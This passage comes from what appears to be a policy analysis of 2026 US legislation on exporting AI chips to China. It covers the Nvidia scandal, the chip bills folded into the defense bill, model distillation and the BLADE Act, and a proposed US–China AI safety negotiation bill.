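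A January 2026 Commerce Department rule capped each chip's sales to China at half its American sales. Khawam reports that the cap would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, roughly twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026. Buying that many would have tripled the country's supply of new chips for the year.

The department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, Lau and colleagues report, citing licensing records that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, released in November. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now classes both as Chinese military companies. By May the chipmakers had not shipped any of the chips, partly because Beijing had told its technology companies to pause H200 orders. The 880,000 figure therefore measures how many chips the administration was willing to sell and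 greatly overstates how many China received. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China, though Reuters found that a blacklisted Chinese university with military ties had bought H200s in October.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that the company had asked the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance for feedback on the department's draft conditions of sale and passed it on to officials, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It isn't clear whether the department adopted any of their changes.

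On October 29, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer, and American investigators suspected it of smuggling chips to China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned on November 12. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

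Jensen Huang testified behind closed doors on December 1. He conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

The scandal gave the chip bills momentum, but members were already moving three of them into the defense bill in July, when Beijing denounced the effort, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The scandal's greater effect was probably to weaken the opposition. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to strip that year's defense bill of the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Republican leaders also have a reason to act before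 January, because Democrats could write stricter terms once they control both chambers.

### The chip bills in the defense bill

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts in the final NDAA. He was the last legislator who needed to approve the bills, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the text, which people familiar with the talks expected within days. Lau and colleagues report that members had also circulated language from the BLADE Act, a bill against copying models, but Eastland doesn't list it among the measures Scott cleared.

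| Bill | Target | Main provision | State in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales and remote use of chips | Blocks exports of the most advanced chips to China | Cleared for the NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Requires a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment | Presses allies to adopt American limits | Cleared for the NDAA |
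| BLADE Act | Copying of American models | Allows export controls and sanctions against the copiers | Not among the three cleared bills |

Both chambers still have to pass a final defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, but this year's bill has divided the parties more than the chip measures have. The House passed its version 219 to 206 in July, and Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version that month over the Iran war and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign "almost anything" in the bill, since he wants money for defense and the war.

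Khawam describes the version of the **AI OVERWATCH Act** that the House committee approved in January. The Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice before licensing a sale of H200-class chips to China, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of each chamber. The bill copies this procedure from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 such resolutions without stopping a sale. The bill would mainly make the chip sales public and give members time to object.

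The department would have to refuse every license for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models. The January version also covered new chips designed to fall just below that limit and canceled existing licenses for H200-class sales.

Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues described the revised version as a permanent ban, while Eastland's later report gives at least 18 months. Both could be right. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) sets no end date for the controls, but officials may change the technical thresholds 18 months after they send Congress a strategy on chip exports. A later administration could then raise the thresholds and allow exports of better chips.

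Under the bill as introduced, officials would also have to certify before each license that the chip sale wouldn't harm the American advantage in total installed computing power. A strict reading of that test would rule out almost any large sale.

The act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. Renting lets a company train a model on hardware it could not legally import. The Commerce Department began to close this gap with an interim rule on November 16. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden had introduced a separate bill on the subject the previous December, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount* reports that the bill is meant to prevent the training of models that could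 enable weapons of mass destruction, carry out automated cyberattacks or evade human oversight. The FRONTIER Act covers similar dangers. A member of Congress can vote to stop Chinese companies from training such models on rented chips without deciding what American companies should do about them.

Tom Cotton's **Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a tracking mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Exporters would have to report chips that were diverted or tampered with. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which signed the September letter for binding safety standards, supports the bill and stresses that it doesn't mandate a particular technology. For example, a company could use periodic on-site audits at data centers that aren't connected to the internet.

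Critics worry that attackers could exploit a tracking mechanism. The same chips go into American government and military computers, so a flaw in the mechanism might let an attacker locate them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The version of the bill it analyzes would also have officials study further mechanisms, including a kill switch. In a September letter, industry groups wrote that even the impression of more government control over American technology would put off foreign buyers.

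These objections are stronger than the claim that tracking may not work. Nvidia has now announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can locate its chips, though it and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Even with tracking, officials would learn of a diversion only after it had happened, and they would then have to act on it.

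The Senate has already passed a smaller bill against smuggling, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which it sent to the House in May. Under the bill, people who report illegal exports could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

**The MATCH Act.** China can also make its own chips if it has the equipment. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the MATCH Act to restrict sales of that equipment, including the deep ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. As introduced, it would give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar limits. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign-made machines that contain American technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).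 Its restrictions would cover whole companies as well as individual factories, so a chipmaker such as SMIC could not buy a machine for an older plant and move it to a more advanced one.

The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the machines and expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators have since softened one provision, which would have barred ASML's engineers from maintaining restricted machines in China. The new version would allow this with American permission. How much the act slows Chinese chipmaking will therefore depend partly on how readily the Commerce Department, which approved the 880,000 chips, gives permission.

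### Do chip sales keep China dependent?

David Sacks defended the H200 decision by arguing that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips, because China would then depend on American suppliers and Washington could use that dependence. He also argued that strict controls had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Jensen Huang made a similar case in his December testimony, arguing that with Nvidia gone, Huawei would have a protected home market in which to build scale and improve its chips.

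The dependence argument works only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent, which it has tried hard to prevent. It told companies not to buy the H20, and later reportedly made them buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January that the country's determination to innovate independently "will remain unwavering" even with Nvidia's chips, and that it was importing "to catch up better". If Beijing means to replace American chips anyway, sales give its developers more computing power in the meantime without giving Washington much lasting influence.

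For now, Huawei mainly lacks manufacturing capacity rather than customers, which limits how much a protected market would help it. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called China's lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. Alibaba's top AI scientist gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, citing the shortage of computing power as the main reason. If Huawei can already sell every advanced chip it makes, extra demand helps it only by raising prices and encouraging investment. The MATCH Act would make that investment less productive by restricting the equipment Huawei's suppliers can buy.

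The argument for selling to China is stronger over ten years, because shortages give China a reason to develop its own chips and the equipment to make them. That matters less if the most important advances in AI come within the next few years than if the competition is long.

The administration compromised by allowing sales with conditions, such as a promise that the Chinese military would not use the chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that officials would struggle to verify such promises, since a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that only a complete ban on AI chip exports to China makes sense. The AI OVERWATCH Act would not impose a complete ban, since it would let H200-class sales continue unless Congress objected.

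The sponsors treated the dependence argument as an open question. The bill as introduced would have the Director of National Intelligence determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it had access to American ones, and how capable its AI would be if it relied entirely on domestic production. Sacks and Pottinger disagree most about these two questions, and Congress may restrict the sales before it has the answers.

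### How distillation copies ability

Chip controls do less to protect the lead if Chinese companies can copy what American computing power has produced. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The work has four steps:

1. The developer prepares a large set of prompts, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and collects the answers, with the reasoning if the model shows any.
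3. It throws out bad answers, for example programs that fail a test.
4. It trains its own model to give answers like the ones that remain.

The method saves computing power because the weaker model doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. But the developer still needs chips and a competent model to start with. The copy also learns mostly what the prompts cover, and it can't learn from answers the stronger model refuses to give.

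Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is about distillation without permission. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, describes Chinese companies using fraudulent accounts and evading technical controls to collect answers on a large scale. The White House science office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation on April 23, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. FDD Action (2026) calls the practice a loophole in the chip controls, since a Chinese company can copy an American model without the computing power needed to develop an equal one.

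Copying is also a safety concern. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) points out that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. An American company might take months to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a copier could publish a version without that training. A domestic safety law would do little about this unless it also made copying harder.

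It is hard to judge from outside how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because a copier's prompts look much like an ordinary customer's. Kimi K3 matched or beat Claude Fable 5 at some kinds of coding, although Moonshot had had little time to copy that model, which suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. Kimi K3's weakness in hacking is more consistent with heavy copying. The best evidence would come from stopping distillation and seeing whether Chinese models improved more slowly.

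### What Congress proposes to do about copying

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43 to 0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The act's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, wants the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of the foreign organizations behind them. Officials could then sanction those organizations or add them to the Entity List, which restricts their purchases of American technology.

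The Senate's BLADE Act, from August, takes much the same approach and adds cooperation with industry to improve detection. Scott sponsored it with Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, and the Democrats Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada. In *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026), Kim says he wants to keep "as large a lead as possible" over competitors and adversaries. Neither bill's sponsors describe any new duty for American developers, so opponents of regulation can support the bills more easily.

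The Center for Data Innovation favors legislation but considers the House bill's definition of model extraction too broad, because it relies heavily on violations of a company's terms of service. A company might widen what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms, and a foreign researcher who broke a minor rule could fit the same definition as a state-backed laboratory.

Sanctions also come after the copying. They might deter a large company that wants American customers or technology, but would matter less to one that the US government has already cut off. Better detection could stop some copying in progress, though a determined copier can spread its prompts across many accounts. American developers have the most direct control, since they can limit who uses their best models and how much of their reasoning the models show. Both precautions reduce sales or make the product less useful.

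### The Liccardo-Kiley bill

Chip controls and sanctions leave Chinese developers free to take any risk they can afford. In September Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, a fellow Californian who was elected as a Republican, proposed negotiating limits that would apply to both countries. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* describes the main provisions:

- **Expert talks.** The bill would remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese ones.
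- **Negotiations.** The State Department and other agencies would seek binding safeguards on testing, independent audits, transparency and incident reports, with a way to verify compliance.
- **A hotline.** The two governments would have a direct line for urgent warnings about serious AI risks or incidents.
- **Shared tests.** CAISI would receive authorization for $100 million, ten times its current yearly budget, and would bring experts together to develop common standards for testing and verification.

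The talks would cover loss of human control, failures to keep AI systems aligned with their intended purposes, major cyber dangers, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Congress would get monthly updates. The bill would also have the Commerce Department seek protection against distillation, one of the complaints behind the BLADE Act.

Liccardo expects members to object that Beijing can't be trusted. "We don't talk to the Chinese because we trust them," he said, and compared the talks to those with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He wants technical work to begin before the two countries' leaders negotiate, because they would need agreed measurements first. That order makes sense, since a promise not to release models above some level of danger means little until both sides can test for it in the same way.

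The limits on sharing could make that work difficult. American participants could not reveal proprietary information, anything that would help with distillation, or sensitive information about cybersecurity and national security. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains sensitive information about how to attack one. Experts could probably agree on how to run tests and report results without exchanging the most dangerous tasks, but each side would then have to trust part of the other's work, and verification is supposed to remove the need for that trust.

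An agreement to limit training would also require each country to know roughly how much computing power the other was using. The tracking in the Chip Security Act could help with American chips in foreign data centers, but not with Huawei's chips. This somewhat strengthens the case for selling chips to China, because its computing power would be easier to check if it relied on American chips.

### Xi's visit to Washington

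Xi Jinping's state visit in the week of September 23 was an opportunity for such talks. Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and standards for frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Other Senate Democrats used the visit to demand stricter chip controls. Chuck Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", and Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set chip policy by law instead of leaving it to negotiations that technology executives attend. The White House replied that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

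The visit seems to have changed little on AI safety. Trump had said beforehand that he did not plan to pursue joint guardrails, and later in September he rejected combining American and Chinese work on AI. Xi had called in July for AI to remain under human control, so the two governments could at least have discussed that aim.

China objects to the measures that Congress is closer to passing. Its government said earlier in 2026 that this kind of export legislation "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order" and disrupt chip supply chains. Chinese officials may be less willing to discuss safety with a country that is cutting off their chips, or more willing if they expect to fall behind and want to slow that country down.

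Because chip limits are only Commerce Department rules, a president can relax them in return for something, as Trump has done for revenue. The AI OVERWATCH Act would remove that power for the most advanced chips. This would prevent another deal like the one for the H200, but it would also prevent a president from offering Beijing those chips in return for verified limits on dangerous AI, unless Congress changed the law.
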